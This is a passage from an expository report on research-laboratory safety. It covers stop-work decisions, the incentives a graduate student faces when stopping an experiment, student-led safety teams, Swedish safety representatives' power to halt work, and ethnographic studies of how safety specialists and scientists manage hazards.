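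Permission to stop work can also hurt the people who receive it. Many companies ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues point out that such a policy makes stopping a duty, which lets the company hold workers accountable if there is an accident. A student who signs such a pledge in the first week takes on part of the blame for a future accident, but may still be unable to risk an argument with the PI.

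### Stopping as an ordinary part of the job

Jop Havinga, a safety researcher, spent three months at a water utility studying how its safety system affected everyday work. He rode along with six maintenance crews, ten operators in all, as they repaired leaks and burst pipes. He became interested in the decision to stop work when he overheard two fairly new employees discussing which jobs they should hand over to somebody else.

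The study counted a stop whenever a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with the usual crew, and also when they only considered it. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs. On more than half the days that Havinga observed, somebody stopped at least one job.

These figures include jobs that crews handed over for reasons other than danger, such as a shift that was about to end or a repair that would have cut off customers' water at dinner time. Crews also handed over jobs that needed more people or better equipment, which usually made the work both easier and safer.

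Written procedures had little direct effect. Before hazardous tasks, crews filled in a checklist of precautions on a tablet and were supposed to cancel the job if they could not meet a requirement without special permission. All but one crew said at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. Some ticked the item anyway, some left it blank and others put a cross beside it, but they all did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that another crew would arrive with the same tools and face the same problem.

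Havinga saw only one checklist requirement lead to a stop. An operator arrived at a job and found it was inside a railway corridor, where the rules required a rail observer. The operator knew the rule without opening the checklist, and phoned the dispatchers and a supervisor to say the job needed an observer. Stopping made sense because the next crew would have one.

This suggests that stopping makes work safer only if something changes before the work resumes, such as the equipment, the people, what they know or the time of day. Otherwise, a stop delays the exposure to danger and may add to it. Crews at the utility disliked leaving a job once they had dug a hole, because they would have to either leave it open to the public or fill it in for someone else to dig out again.

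Several features of the utility made stopping easy. Dispatchers took jobs back without asking crews to justify themselves, since nobody expected the first crew to finish every job. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not suffered for it. New employees learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade. Stopping was harder when customers had no water, or when the job was urgent and no other crew was free. Crews at the most remote depot talked most about the burden that stopping put on colleagues, probably because they often heard what happened to the jobs they handed over.

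Stopping work looked much easier in Havinga and colleagues' observations than in Weber and colleagues' focus groups, and part of the difference probably comes from the methods. People in a focus group about stopping for safety are likely to remember awkward confrontations, while an observer riding with a crew also sees routine handovers. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast *The Safety of Work*, David Provan, who worked on the focus-group study, acknowledged that his team never watched anyone decide to stop, and Havinga said there are probably many difficult stop-work decisions too. The observations cover only a few crews at one utility, so they show that stopping can be easy, but not that it usually is.

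A graduate student is in a less favourable position than a water-main repair crew, because a thesis experiment belongs to one person and there is rarely anyone else to take it over. Havinga and colleagues suggest involving workers in planning, teaching them when to hand over a job, and giving them another way to get it done. A laboratory could do something similar by training a technician to take over hazardous distillations, or by keeping fresh solvent in stock. The student could then ask for help instead of announcing that the experiment is unsafe.

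### An illustration: who pays for the stop?

In a hypothetical example, an experiment has a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost $2 million, and stopping work would cost $5,000 and remove the danger. The expected loss from carrying on is 0.01 × $2,000,000, or $20,000, so stopping saves $15,000 on average. The organization should want a stop whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.25 percent, which is $5,000 divided by $2 million.

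Most of the $2 million would fall on the university and on people other than the student who would have to call the stop. Suppose the student values their own share, including the risk of injury and the loss of samples, at $50,000. At a 1 percent chance of an accident, stopping is then worth $500 to the student. If the delay to their degree and the supervisor's displeasure feel like a loss of $1,500, a student who considers only these two amounts will carry on.

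The student stops only if the chance of an accident multiplied by $50,000 exceeds the student's own cost of stopping. The table shows what happens as that cost falls.

| Private cost of stopping | Decision at a 1% chance of an accident | Student stops if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Carries on | 3% |
| $300 | Stops | 0.6% |
| $125 | Stops | 0.25% |
| $0 | Stops | 0% |

If stopping work costs the student $1,500 personally, the student stays silent about any risk between 0.25 and 3 percent, even though the organization would gain from a stop. Reducing that cost to $300 closes most of the gap, even if the student is no braver or better informed. The PI might reduce it by extending a deadline and thanking the student in front of the group. Many students would also care about a labmate's injury, which would raise the $50,000 they have at stake and make them more willing to stop.

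If stopping cost the student nothing personally, the student would stop for any risk, including risks too small to justify spending $5,000. A cheap way to check a doubt largely solves this problem. If Berkeley's informal pause cost $100 and resolved the doubt just as well, it would be worthwhile even at a 0.005 percent risk. A slow restart makes stopping harder to justify. If a committee's review raised the cost of the stop to $25,000, the organization itself would lose by stopping at a 1 percent risk.

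Lowering the private cost of stopping does not help if the person underestimates the danger. Suppose the true chance is 1 percent but the student believes it is 0.1 percent. Stopping then seems worth only $50 to the student, who carries on even if the private cost falls to $300. The organization would make the same mistake if it relied on the student's estimate, because the expected loss would seem to be $2,000, which is less than the cost of the stop. The crew of Deepwater Horizon similarly underestimated the danger once they had accepted the bladder effect.

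### Do stop-work policies reduce injuries?

No published study appears to link stop-work policies to injury rates. Havinga and colleagues noted in 2021 that few studies had even examined what stopping work is like for workers. The claim that these policies prevent injuries therefore rests on argument and individual cases.

Such a study would be difficult. The offshore rule came with several other new requirements, so a fall in injuries after June 2013 would not show which of them worked. The number of stops is also a poor measure, since a site with many stops might have an alert workforce or a lot of hazards. And when someone stops a job that would have gone wrong, there is usually no accident to record. Researchers would need to compare injuries at similar sites that adopted the policy at different times.

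American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason, but from the 1970s, courts in more and more states forbade dismissals that punished workers for claiming compensation for an injury or reporting wrongdoing. The number of states whose courts recognized the broader legal principle behind these rulings rose from 15 in 1980 to 42 in 1990. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) used the different adoption dates to compare changes in injury rates between states. They found that the protection reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13 percent. The effect appeared in the year after a state adopted the protection and lasted several years.

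Laws passed by state legislatures had less consistent effects and worked better where employers faced larger penalties for breaking them. The court-made protection also had a larger effect in unionized workplaces, where workers had more help filing claims. Both findings suggest that a promise of no retaliation is more effective when someone can enforce it.

This evidence supports stop-work authority only indirectly. Johnson and colleagues studied compensation claims and whistleblowing, and they think injuries fell mainly because employers expected unsafe conditions to cost them more. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. An employer who repairs a machine for fear of a complaint prevents an injury without anyone stopping work.

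*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for state laws against lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. Among workplaces belonging to the same firm, injuries fell in states that adopted such laws relative to states that did not. The analysis suggests that headquarters monitored workplaces in the adopting states more closely and that workloads there became less intense, so here too the benefit may have come from what managers did.

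Neither kind of law deals with a graduate student's main worries. A PI can delay a degree or write a lukewarm reference without dismissing or suing anyone, and the student would find it hard to prove that either was retaliation.

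## Safety representatives chosen from among researchers

A student who objects to a colleague's experiment can seem quarrelsome, even when the objection is sound. Research organizations can make objecting easier by giving one researcher the job of raising safety problems. This representative works in the laboratory every day and notices things that an inspector who visits twice a year will miss. But representatives are often junior and depend on the principal investigator as much as their colleagues do.

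Three different roles have similar names. In many American universities, each research group has a safety officer, usually a student or postdoc. Some departments also have a volunteer team of students and postdocs who promote safety in all its laboratories. In Sweden, a union normally chooses safety representatives, and the law gives them their powers. The table compares the three roles. The American entries are mostly based on the University of Minnesota, as described in *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives* (Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues, 2025). The Swedish entries draw on *Safety representatives*, by Sweden's workplace regulator, Arbetsmiljöverket.

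| | Safety officer in a research group | Researcher-led team | Swedish safety representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The PI, or they volunteer | They volunteer or apply to the team | The local union, or the workers if there is none |
| Knowledge | The group's daily work | Laboratories across a department | The workplace, plus training guaranteed by law |
| Time | One or two years, alongside research | A few hours a month, sometimes for a small stipend | Usually three years, with a right to time off for the role |
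| Protection | No special protection | No special protection, but members act as a group | Keeps existing terms of employment and is not liable for losses that a stop causes |
| Power | Advises colleagues | Scores laboratories and reports to department heads | Demands changes, appeals to the regulator and halts dangerous work |

### Safety officers in research groups

Every research group in Minnesota's chemistry and chemical engineering departments has one or two laboratory safety officers, most of whom volunteer. They pass safety information on to their group, tell colleagues where to find help and step in when a problem arises.

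At other universities, the PI often decides who does the job. Safety specialists and researchers compared their experiences in Martin's *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*, an online discussion of a paper with the same title. Participants from the University of Chicago and the University of North Carolina said that the PI appoints the officer, and at Chicago the PI may also fill the role. One participant had spent a year as understudy to the previous officer, but another said that their PI changed the officer every one to three years with little handover or training. At the University of Connecticut, nobody in the department seemed to know what the officers were supposed to do, and students who took the job seriously became frustrated because they had little support in their own laboratories.

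These are anecdotes from people who care enough about safety to join such a discussion, so they cannot show how common the problems are. But they suggest a weakness in the role itself. Basbug and colleagues found that some PIs already leave inspectors' complaints to a student, and appointing a safety officer can make that practice official. The PI also controls how much time the officer can spend on safety, and can replace an officer who becomes a nuisance.

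### How researcher-led teams spread

The first modern team began at Minnesota in 2012, when Dow Chemical was looking for ways to strengthen safety in academic research. The heads of the two departments recruited seven volunteers from the existing safety officers, and mentors from Dow helped them assess laboratory practices and attitudes. The volunteers called themselves the Joint Safety Team.

The team now has four committees of five people each. They inspect laboratories, survey researchers, train the safety officers and produce posters and newsletters, including some for the toilets. Members attend an hour-long meeting each month and may spend another one to three hours on their tasks. The departments pay each member $200 a semester.

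Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik interviewed 16 teams at American universities for *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*. Nearly all the teams were in chemistry or a closely related field. Teams often learned from one another, and Dow and ExxonMobil ran programmes that encouraged new teams. Northwestern University's team, the Research Safety Student Initiative, organizes its own version of Minnesota's laboratory visits.

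Malcolm Casadaban, a professor at the University of Chicago, died in 2009 from infection with the plague bacterium, and two years later another bacterium put a researcher in hospital. Zinn recounts in *Lessons Learned from the Creation and Development of a Researcher-Led Safety Organization* that the university responded by creating an Office of Research Safety under the vice president for research. Students and postdocs later formed the Joint Research Safety Initiative, which covers chemistry and molecular engineering. They found that the university had never written down what a group's safety contact should do, and they agreed on a minimum list of duties with its safety offices.

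In early 2019 the Chicago team tried out Minnesota's laboratory visits in twelve laboratories, about a quarter of those in each field. Every research group takes part at Minnesota, but the Chicago laboratories volunteered, so they may have been among the better-run ones. Some of the volunteer judges found it awkward to start an inspection, and many were unsure how to score particular situations.

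None of these three teams can order a laboratory to do anything. The Minnesota team never intended to take over the EHS office's compliance work, and Chicago's visits carried no threat of punishment. This lack of authority probably makes researchers more willing to show visitors their problems, but it also means the teams rely on the goodwill of senior people. Almost every team that Martin and colleagues interviewed said active support from professors was critical, and each had started with a "champion", such as a department head or a member of the EHS staff, who could keep it going as students left. Most teams worked with EHS, but a few avoided it because they saw its staff as the university's police.

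### The Minnesota team's evaluation of its own work

Once a semester, safety officers from three or four research groups visit one another's laboratories. A visiting officer scores each laboratory from 1 ("needs attention") to 5 ("exemplary") on about 13 items, such as protective equipment, chemical labels and waste. The highest-scoring laboratory in each department gets its name on a plaque.

Adrahtas and colleagues, most of whom belonged to the departments the team serves, analysed scores from 19 semesters between fall 2012 and spring 2022. An average of 51 research groups took part each semester. They conclude that the team made laboratories safer, mainly because the share of items needing attention fell. It fell steeply after the first visits and kept falling each semester for two years before levelling off.

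That is what one would expect if peer inspection works, but the team changed its scoring at the same time. In fall 2012, officers could answer only "yes" or "no". From spring 2013, they chose among three ratings. Low ratings halved between those two semesters, and the new scale may explain part of the drop. Later changes to the scale also moved the average score.

| Semester | Change in scoring | Change in average score |
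|---|---|---|
| Spring 2013 | Three ratings replaced "yes" and "no" | −9.6% |
| Spring 2015 | Each rating got detailed written criteria | −8.7% |
| Fall 2015 | Two intermediate ratings were added | +8.9% |
| Fall 2017 | High ratings needed a written reason or a photograph | −8.6% |

Apart from these jumps and a dip after the pandemic, the average stayed fairly steady for a decade. There are no scores from before the team existed, and no similar department without a team to compare with. Other universities' teams have not published their scores. Adrahtas and colleagues acknowledge that the team designed its forms for internal use, and they call for a study planned from the start to measure the effect.

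From fall 2014 onwards, laboratories nearly always had more items needing attention in the fall than in the spring. The most likely reason is that many new people arrive in the summer, while experienced officers are busy training them and the team suspends most of its activities. Officers also visited laboratories with hazards like their own in the spring and laboratories with more varied hazards in the fall, which may have led them to judge the two groups differently. Fall results were still worse after the team swapped this arrangement in 2020, which makes the summer explanation more convincing. A safety system that relies on students is therefore weakest when many newcomers are arriving.

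The pandemic created an unplanned test of whether officers judge their own laboratories as strictly as other people's. The team cancelled its visits in spring 2020, and for the next two semesters the officers inspected their own laboratories and gave fewer low ratings. When visits by other groups resumed in fall 2021, the share of low ratings doubled and the average score fell to 69.4 percent, the lowest on record, compared with 79.9 percent in fall 2019. The average recovered to 78.0 percent by spring 2022.

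There may have been fewer problems in 2020 because fewer people were working in the laboratories, and officers could fix faults before scoring their own laboratories. But the doubling in recorded problems as soon as outsiders returned suggests that officers had stopped noticing some hazards or were reluctant to report them.

The university's EHS staff found more problems than the student team did. EHS rated more than 20 percent of laboratories unacceptable on half of the items it checked. In the fall 2021 peer visits, only one item, the age of chemical waste, got a low rating in that many laboratories. The two groups used different criteria, and the students were stricter than EHS on waste. Laboratories must correct the faults that EHS finds and report back, but the student team cannot require them to do so.

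The team also asks researchers each semester what would stop them from talking to a labmate about an unsafe practice. The most common answer has always been that they would speak up. Those who would hesitate mostly cited the other person's seniority or thought the practice was not very dangerous. The share who said they had spoken up or would do so was unusually high in four semesters between 2017 and 2020, but has been below average since the pandemic began. Adrahtas and colleagues count the survey as evidence of a better safety culture, but the recent figures are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

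### A workshop for future team leaders

Miller and Tyler, in *Impact of a pilot laboratory safety team workshop*, tested whether a three-hour workshop could prepare students to start laboratory safety teams. They held it at an American Chemical Society meeting in New Orleans in spring 2018. It covered risk assessment, safety culture, who is responsible for what in a university, and how to plan a team. Fifteen of the 22 participants were students, and they rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5 before and after the workshop.

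The table shows the size of each change as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large and one between 0.5 and 0.8 is moderate.

| Statement | Direction | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could teach others about chemical safety | Up | 1.10 | 0.002 |
| I am familiar with what a chemical safety professional does | Up | 1.07 | 0.001 |
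| I know where to go to learn more about chemical safety | Up | 0.56 | 0.026 |
| My institution values laboratory safety | Down | 0.53 | 0.004 |
| My institution gives me the resources to work safely | Down | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| My institution has organized safety programmes across laboratories | Down | 0.88 | 0.003 |

Students left more confident in themselves. They were also less impressed by their universities, probably because they had heard what other universities do. They did not become significantly more comfortable asking labmates to work more safely, the skill a safety officer needs most. Miller and Tyler think these students may already have had supportive labmates.

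Miller and Tyler acknowledge that the study is too small to support broad conclusions. It had no comparison group, and the participants had chosen to attend because safety interested them. They rated more than 30 statements twice, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance, although chance is unlikely to explain the two strongest results. The surveys measured how students felt but did not track what they later did in their laboratories.

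### Swedish representatives can stop work

In Sweden, every workplace with at least five regular workers must have a safety representative. Akavia (2025), a union for graduates, lists the representative's rights, including training, time off, access to documents and participation in planning changes that affect safety. A representative can ask the employer to fix a problem and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, take the matter to the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket).

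Representatives can also halt work without asking anyone, but the danger to life or health must be serious and immediate, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. The scientists' union Naturvetarna tells its members that the danger must come from a specific task and leave no time to reach the manager, so a general worry about a laboratory's habits would not be enough.

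Sweden's Work Environment Act also lets safety representatives halt work that somebody does alone, which could matter for experiments that run overnight. They can stop work by agency workers as well as employees, and enforce a ban that the regulator has already imposed. They are not liable for any damage that a stop causes, so a university could not make a representative pay for a ruined experiment. Pappers' *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), the paper workers' union's form for recording stops, reproduces the text of the law.

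Suppose the representative is a technician who finds a colleague boiling the old ether described earlier. The technician orders the work to stop, tells the employer and writes down the reason. If the employer agrees that the danger is serious and immediate, the employer and technician remove the danger together, perhaps by testing for peroxides. Work resumes when the technician agrees that it is safe, and nobody needs to contact the regulator.

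If the employer disagrees, it must call Arbetsmiljöverket, which normally inspects the workplace that day or the next. The regulator then either prohibits the work or allows it to restart at once. Both sides have three weeks to appeal to a court. Neither a PI nor the university's leadership can therefore overrule the technician. At Michigan, by contrast, the head of EHS, a university employee, settles such disputes.

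Student safety representatives cannot order work to stop, so a student who found the flask would have to warn people and fetch someone with that authority, much as at Michigan. The restriction applies to that role, so a doctoral student employed by the university could presumably serve as an ordinary representative and halt work.

### How often representatives use this power

Nobody knows how many stops Swedish representatives call each year, because Arbetsmiljöverket hears about a stop only when an employer disputes it. The table gives the figures from the agency's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*.

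| Year | Disputed stops | Of these, in education | Inspections after disputed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 13 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 14 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 16 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 11 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 19 | 51 |

Education includes schools, and the most common reasons for stops across all workplaces were threats or violence and problems with the indoor environment, so few of these cases are likely to have involved research laboratories.

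The annual report does not give the number of stops upheld by the regulator, Arbetsmiljöverket. Many disputes never reach a ruling because the regulator first encourages the two sides to find a solution themselves. A stop resolved this way may still have achieved its purpose, so even a complete count of rulings would not show how often representatives were right.

Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, so in 2025 there was roughly one disputed stop for every 860 of them. Representatives may seldom need to halt work because employers know they can. They may also be reluctant to do it, or may call many stops that employers accept. The figures don't show which of these explanations apply, or whether representatives prevent injuries. British researchers have studied the latter question in factories.

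Representatives more often take the slower route of appealing to the regulator, Arbetsmiljöverket. In 2025 they asked it to intervene 469 times after an employer had failed to satisfy them, including 68 times in education. This route suits the problems that inspectors at Eastern kept finding, such as badly stored waste, because they are seldom dangerous enough to justify a stop.

### Why people hesitate to take the role

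In 2023 the Swedish government asked the regulator, Arbetsmiljöverket, how to persuade more people to become safety representatives. The regulator's report, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), added up figures for the three main union confederations and found a total of 95,977 representatives, compared with about 100,000 in 2012, when fewer people were in work.

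A research company held six focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organizations. The union groups named these obstacles:

- too little time, because ordinary work comes first
- too little training after the basic course
- a lack of authority
- fear of conflict with managers and colleagues
- insecure jobs, since people may see a representative as a troublemaker

Employers' groups agreed that conflict and poor training discourage people, but thought that most representatives had enough time. The organizations chose the participants, all of whom had at least eight years' experience in their roles. Newcomers might have given different answers, and the discussions cannot show how common each obstacle is.

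People complained of a lack of authority even though the law in their country lets representatives halt work. In Huising's terms, representatives have formal authority but not always manifest authority, which also requires managers and colleagues to accept it. Naturvetarna (2026) described employers who had kept safety representatives out of decisions, citing confidentiality and administrative burden. The union obtained symbolic damages for the representatives and for itself.

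Student representatives face additional difficulties. The national federation of student unions said in an interview for the review that they serve short terms, often lack the necessary knowledge and have no organized support. They must also fit the role around their studies, and their studies may suffer.

In October 2026 the Labour Court ruled that safety representatives may not act for an individual without that person's consent, although three of its seven members disagreed (Lund, 2026). A postdoc whose supervisor pressures them to work alone at night might therefore have to agree before a representative could take up their case. Johan Holm, a law lecturer quoted by Lund (2026), said the ruling makes representatives' job harder.

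### Can a student police the person who writes their reference?

The main objection to all these roles is that the representative needs the PI's goodwill, above all a good reference. Minnesota's survey found that seniority discourages people from challenging even a labmate, and a PI is more senior than anyone else in the group. The students at Miller and Tyler's workshop were almost as comfortable taking safety questions to their PIs as to their colleagues, but asking a PI for advice is much easier than telling one to stop.

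Legal protection is one way to shield representatives from retaliation. A Swedish employer cannot cut a representative's pay for stopping work or sue the representative for the cost of the delay, and a union will usually defend the representative if the employer tries. This protection helps a technician with a permanent job more than it helps a postdoc who will soon need a reference for another job.

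Pooling representatives across groups avoids some of the problem. At Minnesota, officers rate other groups' laboratories, so each brings their own PI a score that an outsider gave and doesn't have to make the criticism themselves. Low ratings became much more common when outside visits resumed in 2021, which suggests that this makes inspections more candid. The survey adds further protection, because the team takes anonymous results to the department heads. But a PI who doesn't care about the score can ignore it, as some PIs at Eastern ignored official inspectors.

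A representative can also raise a concern without going through the PI. Minnesota's safety officers can report an unsafe laboratory to EHS or the department's safety committee. In Sweden, a workplace with several representatives has a chief safety representative who can halt work anywhere on the site. A junior colleague therefore only has to pass on the concern. But a PI with six people in the group may easily guess who complained. Regular visits from other groups make guessing harder, since a visitor could have noticed the same problem.

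Sweden also has about 1,500 regional representatives, who do not work at the places they visit and have nothing to fear from the managers there. Daver (2026) explains in *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud* that they may enter only workplaces where their union has members and there is no safety committee. A university with a committee can keep them out, even though they would seem ideal for a small research group. Lund (2026) reports in *Fler arbetsgivare rundar regionala skyddsombud* that, according to unions, more employers are now turning regional representatives away by citing a central committee elsewhere in the organization, though a court has rejected that argument.

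A simpler remedy is to choose somebody who does not need a reference from the PI. One participant in Martin's discussion had worked in two laboratories in the 1980s where permanent staff sat on safety committees with professors. The staff spoke more frankly than graduate students can, and knowing the people who ran the buildings for a long time helped them get things fixed. Another participant said that few of their own laboratories have full-time staff. Where a department employs a senior technician or laboratory manager, that person is probably better placed than a student to confront a PI, and students can bring their concerns to them.

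## Safety professionals who work inside the laboratories

Embedded safety professionals report to the safety office but work regularly inside research groups, so they see much of what a safety representative sees. They also do not need a reference from the professor. A laboratory manager can speak more frankly to a professor than a student can, but still works for that professor.

The best evidence on whether having safety professionals work inside laboratories is effective comes from Eastern University, where two groups of specialists oversaw the same 71 laboratories in different ways. Huising shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, returned several days a month over 22 months, and conducted 61 interviews.

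### The chores that one group kept

The university's radiation-safety staff, known as health physicists, had the same role for radioactive materials as the biosafety officers had for biological ones. Most people in each group held a master's degree. A laboratory that broke either group's rules could lose the right to use the material. The two arrangements differed mainly in who did the routine tasks.

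| | Biosafety officers | Radiation-safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Contractors and the laboratories dealt with it | Collected it themselves |
| Supplies and equipment | Left to the laboratories and other departments | Delivered supplies and calibrated Geiger counters |
| Large spills | Hired a contractor | Cleaned them up themselves |
| Visits | Once a year, by arrangement | Two or three times a month, unannounced |
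| Main contacts | The PI and one designated person | Everyone at the bench |
| Complaints during the fieldwork | 13 | 7 |
| Complaints that reached managers | 11 | 0 |

Hospital staff use the term "scut work" for menial tasks that a less qualified person could do. Sociologists had generally thought that professions gain by handing these tasks to others, because clients may doubt the expertise of someone they see carrying waste. The biosafety officers wore office clothes and did nothing menial in the laboratories, while a radiation specialist with a doctorate in nuclear medicine might lie under a bench to check a sink trap.

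Each group's founders had divided the work this way decades earlier, according to their own preferences. That strengthens the comparison, because neither group had chosen its approach in response to difficult laboratories.

### From routine visits to deference

Radiation-safety staff came into the laboratories at least every two weeks to collect waste, deliver supplies and check for contamination. Researchers got used to having them around, whereas a visit from a biosafety officer was unusual.

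The radiation staff visited laboratories often and learned things that were not in research plans. They knew which groups expected their waste to be removed immediately, who responded to teasing and who had to be threatened. One specialist, who had worked at Eastern for 40 years, watched for tense laboratories that were close to a discovery or a publication and visited them more often, because people made mistakes at such times. The biosafety officers followed the science closely in journals but knew little about daily laboratory routines. When a new graduate student asked one of them where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, the officer gave the wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions.

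Safety staff who knew what a laboratory needed could do it favours. When the biology department planned to move several laboratories, its members spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire outside contractors to move the chemicals and biological materials. The radiation representative then took about five minutes to offer to survey, pack and move the radioactive materials, provided the laboratories stopped using them two days beforehand. The radiation staff also lent their basement laboratory to a demanding professor who had lost space in a renovation, and moved his refrigerators for him. In return, he gave them useful information about his department.

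These relationships made it easier to correct people. When a radiation specialist found a contaminated needle in the ordinary trash, a researcher protested that the training had been confusing. The specialist admitted that this might be a problem and told her to move the sharps into a proper container. The safety staff retrained the whole laboratory within a week. Biosafety officers issued formal reprimands when they found similar mistakes at their annual inspections, which left researchers angry and still unsure which container to use.

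In the last step, researchers deferred to a rule they disliked. Both groups required laboratory doors to stay shut. One researcher said this meant getting up about 40 times a day, and that opening doors while carrying chemicals could cause a spill. When a radiation specialist heard such complaints, he sympathized but insisted on the rule, and a researcher agreed to try it. Over the next two days, the specialist put his head round the door and waved. His sympathy was credible because he also had to manoeuvre carts through those doors.

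### How the biosafety officers lost control of their field

Researchers complained about both groups, but the radiation staff settled all seven of the complaints about them inside the laboratory. If all 20 complaints had been equally likely to reach managers, the chance that none of those seven did would have been about 1 in 2,000. The complaints were not fully independent, however, because once managers had begun to examine one biosafety rule, researchers had more reason to bring them others.

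For decades such complaints had not harmed the specialists, because nobody collected them. The management system that Eastern built under its consent decree added coordinators, who heard the complaints, and managers, who wanted departments to take over much of the specialists' work. As Huising (2014) describes in *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes*, these managers could make the organization less dependent on its experts only if the experts explained the knowledge that made them indispensable. Experts rarely agree to do that, and Eastern's specialists appeared to cooperate but did not write down what they knew.

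The managers and their allies got around this through what Huising calls "censure episodes". They took the experts' practices one at a time, judged each against the organization's established goals, and relabelled it as a problem. Practices that had worked well for years became open to question and eventually lost their legitimacy.

Researchers asked why they had to keep the laboratory doors closed, and the coordinators asked the EHS manager which regulation required it. The biosafety officers admitted that none did and that they had based the rule on their professional judgement. The coordinators recommended dropping the rule. The debate produced a seven-page procedure, and the university replaced every sign telling people in these laboratories to keep the door closed. One biosafety officer said the change had undercut the group's authority.

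Managers handled several other complaints similarly. They told the officers to write standard procedures, which departments then used to oversee the work themselves. Managers also gave the radiation staff the job of disposing of biological sharps, along with extra people and money for it.

The biosafety officers' advice may still have been good. A rule can be sensible without a law behind it, and the 2014 paper describes the experts' practices as largely successful. The radiation staff's door rule did not have to pass the same test. Researchers reasonably asked why doors had to be closed if the radioactive material was already locked in a refrigerator, but the question never reached a manager. Good relationships kept that rule from being scrutinized, and they could do the same for a pointless rule.

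The radiation staff may have had advantages besides their relationships. Laboratories relied on them for deliveries of radioactive material. A Geiger counter can show researchers contamination on the spot, whereas viral contamination is invisible. Their approach takes a lot of staff time, which Eastern was willing to fund. Huising adds that the approach may not be possible where another occupation already does the menial work.

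### What can go down the drain?

The coordinators who carried complaints to managers also had to win over the laboratories, though they had less expertise than either group of specialists. Huising and Silbey studied how the coordinators kept laboratories "close to compliant", meaning within a tolerable distance of rules that nobody could follow perfectly. They call this "relational regulation" and identify four practices. A question about laboratory sinks illustrates all four.

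The coordinators began by "narrating the gap", or telling one another where the rules did not fit the work. An administrator had set up weekly meetings partly so that they could complain about PIs in confidence, but within the first half hour of the first meeting they were comparing problems instead. In one discussion, a coordinator said the advice was to treat animal blood with bleach, but not to put bleach down the drain.

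They then practised "inquiring without constraint", which meant asking anyone who might know, whatever their job, including scientists, specialists and facilities staff. A coordinator's spouse told them that a 10 percent bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. Laboratories were soaking blood in bleach for one to 30 minutes. The coordinators searched online, consulted the specialists again and settled on 20 minutes.

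"Integrating pluralistic accounts" meant fitting the contradictory answers together. Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured away. One old building had once had a treatment facility, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralized acid. But renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who changed buildings kept their old habits and taught these habits to younger colleagues, so a practice that was legal in one building had spread to buildings with no treatment.

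The final practice was "crafting pragmatic accommodations". The coordinators wanted one simple rule that they could adjust for unusual laboratories. A sticker above the sinks now lists 11 categories of substance that people may pour down the drain, and a contractor collects everything else. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create more waste to collect. The coordinators agreed that the list was imperfect, but thought a cautious rule that everyone understood would produce better compliance.

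Some of the 11 complaints that weakened the biosafety officers' position were also about drains. The officers had tailored their advice to each building's plumbing but had not explained why, so scientists who moved to another building could not have known that the advice no longer applied.

Huising and Silbey think this kind of work requires three conditions:

- **Outside inspection.** The coordinators knew that the EPA would come back to check. In the seventh year after the decree, it accepted that some lapses would always occur, found that the university could detect and respond to them, and lifted the decree.
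- **Unscheduled time.** The job description fixed only an annual meeting with laboratory representatives, two inspections a year and a monthly university-wide meeting.
- **Light supervision.** The coordinators could explore the archives, ask questions outside the university and argue with the leaders of the EHS office.

These conditions do not guarantee success. A few coordinators never joined the group, and some of those left within months. Senior administrators praised the most active coordinators as talented individuals and overlooked how much they had worked out together. Rewarding these coordinators with a full schedule of inspections could have destroyed what made them effective.

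### What scientists do between inspections

A laboratory already has its own safety customs when safety staff arrive. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) describes these customs in a 41-member medical research laboratory. Evans spent about two and a half days a week there for 17 months, learning experiments as a newcomer would. The 33 practices described earlier come from 230 episodes involving hazardous materials that Evans saw or heard about.

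The scientists were strict about official rules that helped them monitor one another. The rules required anyone working with a virus that could infect humans to put a sign on the door and announce the work aloud. Colleagues nodded to show they had heard, and if nobody nodded, the scientist repeated the announcement. The laboratory also had its own rule that nobody could start virus work without first speaking to one of two experienced postdocs.

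Experienced scientists wore lab coats only for particularly hazardous tasks, so a coat warned others to keep away. Newcomers who wore one all the time weakened the signal and attracted mockery, such as the remark that coats are "for when you are cold". The scientists had some good arguments. One postdoc complained that people who dressed carefully for virus work then carried the virus across the laboratory and spun it in a shared centrifuge, where it could spill. The laboratory's senior scientist also made newcomers wear coats in the room with the most hazards. But the mockery put pressure on beginners not to wear coats, and they were the least able to judge when they needed one.

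An annual inspector would miss much of this. Before each inspection, the senior scientist used a stick marked at 18 inches to check the clearance below the ceiling, and the clutter gradually returned afterwards. Scientists often cleaned up spills without calling EHS, because a call could interrupt everyone's work and make the person responsible look incompetent.

Someone who is often at the bench can also catch lapses that colleagues miss. A postdoc had taught a technician to dissect mouse embryos in small droplets, which produced very little waste, but the technician forgot the method and began throwing dishes full of bloody liquid into a bin meant for needles. After Evans asked why their methods differed, the postdoc taught the technician again.

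### When accommodation becomes capture

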